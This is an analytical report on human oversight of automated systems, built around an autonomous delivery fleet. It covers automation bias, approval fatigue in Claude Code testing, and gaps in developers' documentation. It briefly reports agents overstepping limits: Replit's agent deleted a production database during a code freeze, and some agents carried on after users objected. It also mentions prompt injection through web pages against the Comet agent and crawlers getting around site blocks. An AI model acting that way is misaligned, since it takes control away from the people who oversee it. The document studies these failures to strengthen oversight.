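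Redundancy, a second safeguard in case another fails, is the most practical addition. Calvert writes that earlier theory of meaningful human control did not include it. If the overseer's only stop command travels over the mobile network, she loses control of the vehicle in a tunnel. The vehicle could stop by itself after two seconds without a signal and carry a red stop button for passers-by. The record should list each safeguard with the failures it does not cover. For example, an overseer and an automatic stop that depend on the same camera may both fail when mud covers the lens.

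IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper on defence applications, likewise covers human decisions across the entire life of an autonomous system. It is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements, guide ethical discussion and determine who is responsible and accountable. It builds on *Ethically Aligned Design* and on a 2021 document about the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons.

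The missile interceptors show why a whole-life approach makes sense. Their operators have only seconds after activation, so most of the human judgement has to come earlier, from the people who chose the sensors, tested them against friendly aircraft, wrote the rules and decided where to place the system. The delivery vehicle's automatic stop also relies on earlier judgement, since no one has control in the final 3 seconds. Someone set the confidence level the software must reach before it brakes, and a record should name that person and give the test results used to make the decision.

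### Intervening without switching the system off

Many systems give the people overseeing them little control beyond a stop button. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people also need ways to temporarily change an automated process, which then resumes its normal behaviour. He calls this intervenability. His example is a truck's automatic brake, which may activate unnecessarily when cars join the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the brake for a preset time and signal when it was active again.

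Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention, in order of the mental effort they require. Applied to the fleet, they might be:

| Level | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause and resume | Hold a vehicle until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Take over detailed control | Steer a vehicle around roadworks by remote control |
| 3 | Change data, a threshold or a rule for now | Reduce the speed for one delivery |
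| 4 | Change something to learn from the effect | Try another route for an afternoon to see whether it causes fewer alerts |
| 5 | Change behaviour for a future period | Avoid a street during next week's market |
| 6 | Change several connected processes | Delay four vehicles and adjust the deliveries that depend on them |

The fleet's overseer can pause vehicles but cannot steer them, so a record stating only that she has "the power to intervene" would be misleading. The levels also show which interventions suit which person. Pausing a vehicle takes little planning, so the overseer can do it on a busy shift. Rearranging several deliveries requires her to predict side effects, so the depot manager should probably handle it.

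Herrmann wants an interface that shows people when an intervention is possible, when it starts and ends, and who has control during it. People must be able to end an intervention quickly and, where necessary, undo its effects. They should document each intervention and its effects, preferably with the reason. If overseers hold vehicles outside the same school every afternoon, the companies should change the route permanently instead of relying on somebody to remember to hold them.

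A stop button is not enough to ensure human control if the organisation discourages people from using it. Herrmann points out that many employees will reject a machine's output only if their employer protects or encourages such decisions. If the grocery chain judged overseers by the number of late deliveries, for example, each stop would count against them. A record of human control should therefore include any targets or penalties that affect the overseer.

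### Spacing the checks on a software agent

A software agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone watching, so its record needs to show how often somebody checks its work. Li and colleagues offer a way to calculate this. They divide the task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. If each unit is correct with probability at least *p*, provided that the earlier ones were, then a run of *L* units is entirely correct with probability at least *p* raised to the power *L*. If that probability must not fall below a target *τ*, the longest permitted run is:

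*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* at 95% and a target of 50%, a check is due after at most 13 units. A target of 50% is low for anything important. Raising it to 90% cuts the limit to 2 units, which would make the agent almost useless without constant attention. If the agent improved to 99% per unit, the 90% target would allow 10 units.

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, which an operator has to measure in its own setting. It also provides only for checkpoints at regular intervals, but some single steps can do irreversible damage. Li and colleagues therefore add a check before every serious irreversible action. They mention Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. A check every 13 steps would have helped only if one happened to fall just before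 the deletion.

They also want the record to include who may change the agent's goal. A program can check whether code meets its specification, but a person or institution with the proper authority has to decide what the specification should be. If the grocery chain tells an agent to reduce late deliveries and the agent proposes relaxing the limit on wet roads, no test of the code can show whether that is acceptable.

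### Where these accounts disagree

The accounts differ most over whether somebody must be able to intervene while a system is running. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control demands a way to abort. Horowitz and Scharre do not require one, provided that trained people understood the weapon when they launched it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want responsible people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation. Li and colleagues would let the human check move entirely to the design stage if a machine can verify every output, as with a mathematical proof. For the fleet, the sensible answer depends on the function, because a person cannot supervise emergency braking as it happens but has plenty of time to decide about a parked van.

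Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, whether human control is the right aim. Calvert reports the engineer Mary Cummings's argument that people make mistakes when they work with automation and machines do some tasks better, so it would be wiser to certify the machines for those tasks. The 3-second stop supports her argument, since involving the overseer in that decision would cause injuries. Calvert replies, correctly, that certification is itself a form of distal human control, but this makes the concept very broad. If one approval by one official counts as control, almost every system on the market is under human control, and a forum no longer learns anything about a system from being told that it is.

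The five questions avoid much of this dispute because nobody has to decide whether the control as a whole is "meaningful". An entry can record that software makes a decision, that a named engineer set its threshold, and that nobody can intervene in time. Critics can then argue about whether the arrangement is acceptable. They still need the philosophical accounts for that argument, because a complete table could describe an arrangement in which nobody has any useful power.

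Little evidence from working systems supports any of these proposals. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their properties through structured discussion, Calvert derived his principles from the literature, and Herrmann bases his levels on a theory of how people plan actions. Herrmann notes that complete intervention interfaces do not yet exist and would be hard to test in a laboratory, because people need them mostly in rare situations that are hard to reproduce. The numbers in a control record are easier to check. For example, the road authority could visit the depot, trigger a warning without notice and time how long the vehicle takes to stop.

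## Can the people named in the documents control the system?

Overseers often miss errors even when they have the authority and information to correct them. In recent experiments, trained doctors followed wrong diagnoses from a chatbot, and most software testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Other studies found little or no such effect among experts doing familiar work, so the effect depends heavily on the task and the working conditions. The road authority can time the stop command at the depot to confirm that the overseer's button works, but this test doesn't show whether she would notice the cyclist.

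### How attention fails

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to overlook a problem the system did not flag, or to follow its wrong advice. The fleet's overseer might assume that a cycle lane is empty because her screen shows no warning. She might also clear a vehicle because a green tick appears, even though the camera shows a cyclist.

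Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for some time, they may develop what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". Making vehicles more reliable may therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

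The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were shown suggestions labelled as coming from AI while annotating data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably.

Loss of vigilance is a separate problem, since even an overseer who distrusts the vehicles may be looking away at the wrong moment. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that may be so dull that a person's mind wanders. The grocery chain's overseer has no time to look when she has ten vehicles, but the chain can't solve everything by giving her fewer, because with only one she may have almost nothing to watch.

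### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow wrong advice. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted by the researchers in three of the six cases. Three reviewers then scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

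Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the planted errors caused the whole difference in leading diagnoses, the gap was about 29 percentage points in the cases with errors.

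Nobody made the physicians use the chatbot. About 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice. Its main weakness is that it had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. The cases were also fictitious, and half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong. An error that appeared once in a hundred cases might be harder to catch, because the system's correct advice in the other 99 would give the doctor reason to trust it.

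A later trial suggests that a better display can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians saw all the cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light was also a second automated opinion, so it could mislead physicians whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

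The order in which people see information may also matter. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before thinking about the case themselves. The fleet's overseer could look at the raw camera picture and make a provisional choice before the vehicle's assessment appears. This would take a few more seconds per request, which she would have time for with five vehicles but not with eight.

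### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment than the doctors' trials. In a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, the company's software agent for writing and running code. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission request. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

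The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
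| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, 110 dangerous commands would still have got through, compared with 116 for the check alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of those that it missed. A control record that listed the person and the check as two independent safeguards would therefore greatly overstate the protection.

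The testers also did worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". Part of the drop may instead be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who always clicked fastest.

The study's main weakness is that the testers were not protecting their own work, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer whose company could lose its database. But even if developers were three times as careful with their own code, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was defending a decision to stop asking most users for approval by default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not lead to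 safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Overseers may not realise how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Overseers' statements that they feel in control are therefore weak evidence that they can control the system.

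### Does expertise protect people?

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many participants in studies of automation bias had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. It lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and knew little about them. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none.

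However, expertise does not always protect people from being misled by a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital should accept, so these rates do not carry over directly to ordinary practice.

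The grocery chain could reasonably prefer an overseer with years of traffic experience, but it could not infer from her CV that she would catch a vehicle's mistakes.

### Loss of skill

People may also lose the skill they need to judge a system's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that people who repeatedly accept outputs without checking them thoroughly have fewer chances to learn and become less prepared to catch subtle errors. Someone who has not driven in the city for five years may no longer recognise an awkward junction on her screen.

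The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths (polyps) on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish observational study in which the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors got used to working with it. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over the same period.

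*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
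|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This is less reassuring than it appears. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp is from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall in the odds would take their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop almost as large as the Polish one. The study also had no comparison group that worked without the software throughout, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the studies have conflicting results on whether it happens within a few months.

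### What users of software agents do

Field data show how people supervise agents in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

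Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but many interruptions do not correct an error. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic attributes 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified these reasons, and the data come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

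By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were evidently willing to refuse when a request was worth thinking about. In 25% of interactive sessions, users had switched off permission requests from the start.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove poor oversight. Suppose the fleet's overseer receives 1,000 requests to pass an obstacle, of which 30 are unsafe. If she judges every request correctly, she rejects those 30 and approves 97%. If she rejects 30 at random without looking, she also approves 97%, but she can expect to catch only about one of the unsafe requests. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know which requests were unsafe, and the experiment with planted commands provided that information.

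Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was as serious as damage to a working product, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, though not strongly. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

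Many organisations still rely on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened, while 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. But people cannot always stop an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures. In 60 of them, the problem was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop it. In another 42, someone tried to intervene or take over but failed, often because the agent carried on after the user objected. These counts cover failures that came to light, so they do not show how often agents fail overall.

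*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people must supervise agents while the agents are operating, because reviewing finished outputs does not reliably catch errors. Such supervision is sensible for actions that nobody can undo, but the experiments above suggest that a stream of approval requests is a poor way to provide it.

The arrangement can also change quickly. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A company that had written "the user approves each command" in its control record would have had to check whether this was still true.

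### Green's case against relying on oversight

If overseers miss so much, a law that requires human oversight may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, people often make results worse when they override the system, and training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

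He then argues that such policies make it easier to adopt bad systems. If an algorithm is inaccurate or ignores something important, an agency should improve it or stop using it. A rule that requires oversight lets the agency keep the algorithm and add an official who may overrule it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it does change some, the judge's discretion doesn't guarantee that it changes the right ones.

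Oversight policies also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who work with it. Green thinks this happened after a facial recognition error led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit. For the fleet, the danger is that the city permits vehicles that detect objects poorly at night because "a human supervises them", and both companies blame the overseer after an accident.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing people and leaving decisions to the algorithm. An agency would have to justify a system before adopting it. It would first ask whether the use is acceptable, how much the decision depends on individual judgement, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would then test the two together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the practitioners who would use it. It would also plan how to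 monitor the arrangement later. Finally, it would publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

His empirical claim is too strong if it means that oversight never works, given the studies of experts doing familiar tasks. But the proposal requires only the weaker claim that, because results vary so much between tasks, an agency cannot know whether its overseers will catch errors until it tests them. It is fair to expect the agency to provide evidence from such tests.

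Green also argues that better oversight could make matters worse by making unjust systems look more legitimate. This argument has some force for facial recognition, where critics would object to the surveillance itself even if the software never made a mistake. It has little force for the delivery fleet, because the main objection to the vehicles is that they might hit people, and an overseer who reliably prevented this would have answered it.

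### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues begin by asking what an overseer would need to reduce risk. They identify four conditions, and the fleet could fail each one in a different way.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the fleet could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | The stop command does not reach a vehicle in a tunnel |
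| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and the remedies | Her screen omits cyclists that the vehicle has not detected |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide and act | She is in the tenth hour of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | A genuine aim of reducing the risk | Her bonus depends on punctual deliveries |

On their account, an overseer with the first three is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. The same evidence helps a forum decide whether the overseer could have prevented an accident and whether it is fair to blame her. The testers who approved dangerous commands had the power to refuse, and the text in front of them was clear. They seem to have lost attention, and their job made this likely.

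Record-keeping can weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain their decisions may make overseers more careful, but that they may avoid overriding a system if they must file a report each time. If the grocery chain asks for a written reason whenever the overseer stops a vehicle, approval is easier. The chain could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

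*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, turns these conditions into more specific questions. Gaube and colleagues separate three ways monitoring can fail, each of which needs a different remedy. The picture of the cyclist may never have reached the screen, the overseer may not have noticed it, or she may have seen the cyclist without realising that the vehicle would turn. They also ask whether she had the skill, authority and willingness to intervene, and whether any available action would have helped.

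They also distinguish people who oversee single outputs from people who watch for patterns and can redesign the system, and from people who enforce rules and contracts. For example, an overseer can stop one vehicle, but it takes an engineer to notice that all the vehicles fail to detect cyclists on one street. Gaube and colleagues tried out a documentation template based on these ideas in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

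Motivation depends on the job as well as the person. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into the system's strengths and weaknesses, contact with other overseers and a chance to contribute something useful.

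These accounts differ from Green's mainly in emphasis. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, and that in some settings nobody can oversee a system effectively. Green wants policymakers to presume that oversight fails until someone proves otherwise, while the other researchers look for ways to make it succeed.

The conditions are also easier to apply after a failure than before one. Whenever an overseer misses something, a critic can say she lacked knowledge or attention, because Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of either is enough. Neither framework comes with a trial showing that organisations that follow it catch more errors. The companies can use the conditions to decide what to fix, but they have to measure whether the fix worked.

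### The evidence a control record should contain

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need to be evaluated directly. The fleet's companies could do this with planted errors. They would sometimes send the overseer in the control room a seemingly ordinary request containing a recorded picture of a cyclist half hidden behind a van. The vehicle would stay where it was whatever she answered. She should know that these tests happen but not when, and they should be rare enough that she does not come to expect them.

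The results might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted hazards rejected in the first half of a shift | 24 of 25 |
| Planted hazards rejected in the second half | 16 of 25 |
| Safe requests wrongly refused | 60 of 2,000 |
| Planted hazards that the vehicle's own check missed and the overseer caught | 3 of 10 |
| Time within which she decided 95% of requests | 48 seconds (limit: 60) |
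| Conditions | Five vehicles, ordinary eight-hour shifts, software version 4.2 |
| Repeat if | The screen, software, shift length or number of vehicles changes |

Overall, she rejected 40 of 50 hazards (80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%). The breakdown is more useful because it points to a problem in the second half of the shift that shorter shifts might solve. The record should also include wrongly refused requests, since an overseer who refused everything would catch every hazard, but no groceries would be delivered. The row on the vehicle's own check shows whether she adds protection where the software fails, which was the weak point in Anthropic's experiment.

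The record should also state how much human review went into a result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target of 76%. An operator that saw only the accuracy figures might hire too few reviewers.

The fleet's head of operations should set the pass mark before the trial and sign the result. If the overseer misses too many hazards, the head of operations, not the overseer, can shorten the shifts or keep the vehicles in the depot.

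## How complete and accurate is the documentation that developers publish?

Developers publish much more about what their systems can do than about where they fail, and the gaps are especially large for software agents. Researchers can find these gaps by comparing documents with a checklist. Checking whether the published statements are true is harder, because it requires testing the system or seeing the company's internal records.

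### What companies disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual survey of companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models that many products run on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources used to build a company's main model, the model itself and its use after release. Seven companies reported on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or contest the results, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

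The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. Almost every company published capability results, but few published the results of risk tests or enough detail for an outsider to repeat a test.

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
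| Overlap between the training data and the capability tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Safeguards it added to the model after initial training | 8 |
| Tests of how well those safeguards work | 3 |

The overlap figure matters because a model may do well on a test simply by having seen the answers in its training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers document capabilities more than risks because good capability results attract customers, whereas publishing a risk could make lawsuits against the company more likely.

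The survey is a poor guide to how well developers document limitations and human control. The 2025 edition merged its questions on limitations into those on risks. Its oversight indicator covers whether a governing or review body examines the model before release, not whether users can stop it afterwards.

The average fell about 30% from 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only 9 unchanged and made several others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, but now had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for. The sample of companies also changed, and only 7 submitted reports, down from 14. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in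 2024, but not in 2025.

### What is missing for software agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It used public material and corrections from developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. At least two people checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four agents.

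Researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of these gaps were in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. Across those eight fields, information was missing for 66% of entries on agents that automate business tasks, 60% on agents that operate a web browser and 44% on chat agents. Of the other 1,110 entries, 92 (about 8%) were empty.

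The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no internal safety results, and for 23 agents there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts two, so the number probably depends on how strictly one defines such a card.

A card for the underlying model cannot replace documentation of the agent itself, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. Similarly, if the delivery fleet's manufacturer published only bench tests of a vehicle's camera, its documentation would not show how the vehicle behaves at a crossing.

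Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, a customer's only options were to stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. For 12 agents, users either had no usage monitoring or were notified only when they reached a usage limit.

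IBM's results show that openness about a model does not guarantee openness about a product. The company earned the highest Transparency Index score ever for its Granite model, but its watsonx agents were among the four without a documented stop option. A company that uses watsonx agents needs to know how to stop them far more than how much energy IBM used to train Granite.

An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. A developer may have run good tests and kept the results private, or the agent may have a stop button that nobody described. The survey is also almost a year old, and some of the products have changed since.

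### Why a high score proves little

Different surveys can give the same company very different scores. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rates the documentation of xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as about 80% complete, although xAI scored only 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, while more than a third of the Transparency Index concerns data, computing power and other resources. The Atlas also covers a later version of Grok, xAI's model, and used language models for scoring. A buyer can't tell from a score alone how much it reflects each of these differences.

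The documents are also hard to compare. The Atlas project examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. A reader may therefore think information is missing when it is under an unexpected heading. The project also scored 50 models, and most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

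Academic papers have similar gaps, so commercial secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. *AGENT-O* (2026), a project on documenting healthcare agents, scored 279 research papers for completeness. Reporting on governance and safety was incomplete in 82.8% of them, compared with 25.8% for evaluation. Researchers, like companies, seem to find it easier or more rewarding to report how well a system performs than how it is governed and kept safe.

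Even a complete document may describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing. The fleet's manufacturer could fill in every line of its entry for night rain, including the number of crossings and the confidence interval, after testing with one dummy in a white coat. The entry would get the highest completeness score, but the city's road authority could infer little from the miss rate about how often the fleet would fail to detect people in dark clothes.

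### Omissions, false claims and outdated claims

Documentation can mislead readers if it is incomplete, wrong, or out of date, and each problem needs a different check.

| Problem | Example from the fleet | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody tested umbrellas, and the record does not mention them | Compare the record with a list of required entries |
| False claim | The record says the vehicle drove alone, but a safety driver was on board | Repeat the test or inspect the original logs |
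| Outdated claim | The miss rate is for software version 4.2, but the vehicles now run 4.3 | Compare versions and dates, then test again |

The surveys mainly detect omissions. Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, is a clear example. Once a user gave Comet a task, it worked without further approval, and the user could not easily intervene until it had finished. Staufer and colleagues rated it among the most autonomous agents in their survey, but found no safety evaluation of the agent, no testing by outsiders and no performance results. Security researchers found several weaknesses in 2025, including one that let instructions hidden in a web page control the agent. Perplexity had published research on defending against this kind of attack, but had not reported how well Comet resisted it.

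False claims are harder to document, because somebody has to compare the statement with the facts. Another finding about Perplexity comes close to showing one. The company publishes the names its automated web crawlers give when they visit sites, so that site owners can recognise or block them. According to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic names to get around blocks. If Cloudflare is right, a site owner who relied on the published names was misled. But a list of names is not an explicit promise that there are no others, so this may be a serious omission rather than a false statement. A checklist of what developers publish would not have revealed the problem, because the entry for names was filled in.

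Claude Code shows how a claim can become outdated. Staufer and colleagues recorded that coding agents of this type required explicit confirmation before sensitive actions such as editing files and running commands. This stopped being true for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, when Anthropic made its automated check the default.

A new use can have the same effect without any update. HubSpot's Breeze platform requires human approval of an agent's actions by default. But if a customer sets an agent to start automatically, for example when a database changes, the agent can work in the background without approval. So the statement that a person approves each action could be true of a company's first Breeze agent but not its second.

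Developers could prevent some of these misunderstandings by stating which version and use each claim applies to. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index publish a change log, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not disclose how they number and retire versions. Customers may then be unable to tell whether a published result applies to the model they are using.

Companies can also change their documents without announcing it. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines this practice in the safety frameworks of leading developers. Readers can detect such changes only if somebody keeps the earlier text. Staufer and colleagues archived all the web pages they linked to, and an operator could do the same with any document it bases a decision on.

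### Who can check a document

The people who check a document differ in how much they can see and in who pays them.

| Check | What the checkers can see | Who usually pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Potentially everything, including unpublished failures | The developer | Reviewers depend on the company for their jobs |
| Outside testing | How the product behaves, and sometimes internal details | The developer, a charity, a government or the testers | Testers may not know what the company left out |
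| Audit | Internal records, systems and staff, as far as the contract allows | The developer | Auditors may want to keep the client |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers or the industry | Officials may lack time or expertise |

Internal reviewers are best placed to notice that a figure is wrong. In the fleet, a colleague of the test engineers would know about the safety driver, but she might hesitate to delay a release that her manager wants. Outsiders can be more frank, though they may not know what to look for. Developers invited reports of security flaws for 18 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, sometimes offering rewards, but only three agents had documented third-party testing. A programme that rewards people for finding flaws does not require anyone to check the claims in a system card.

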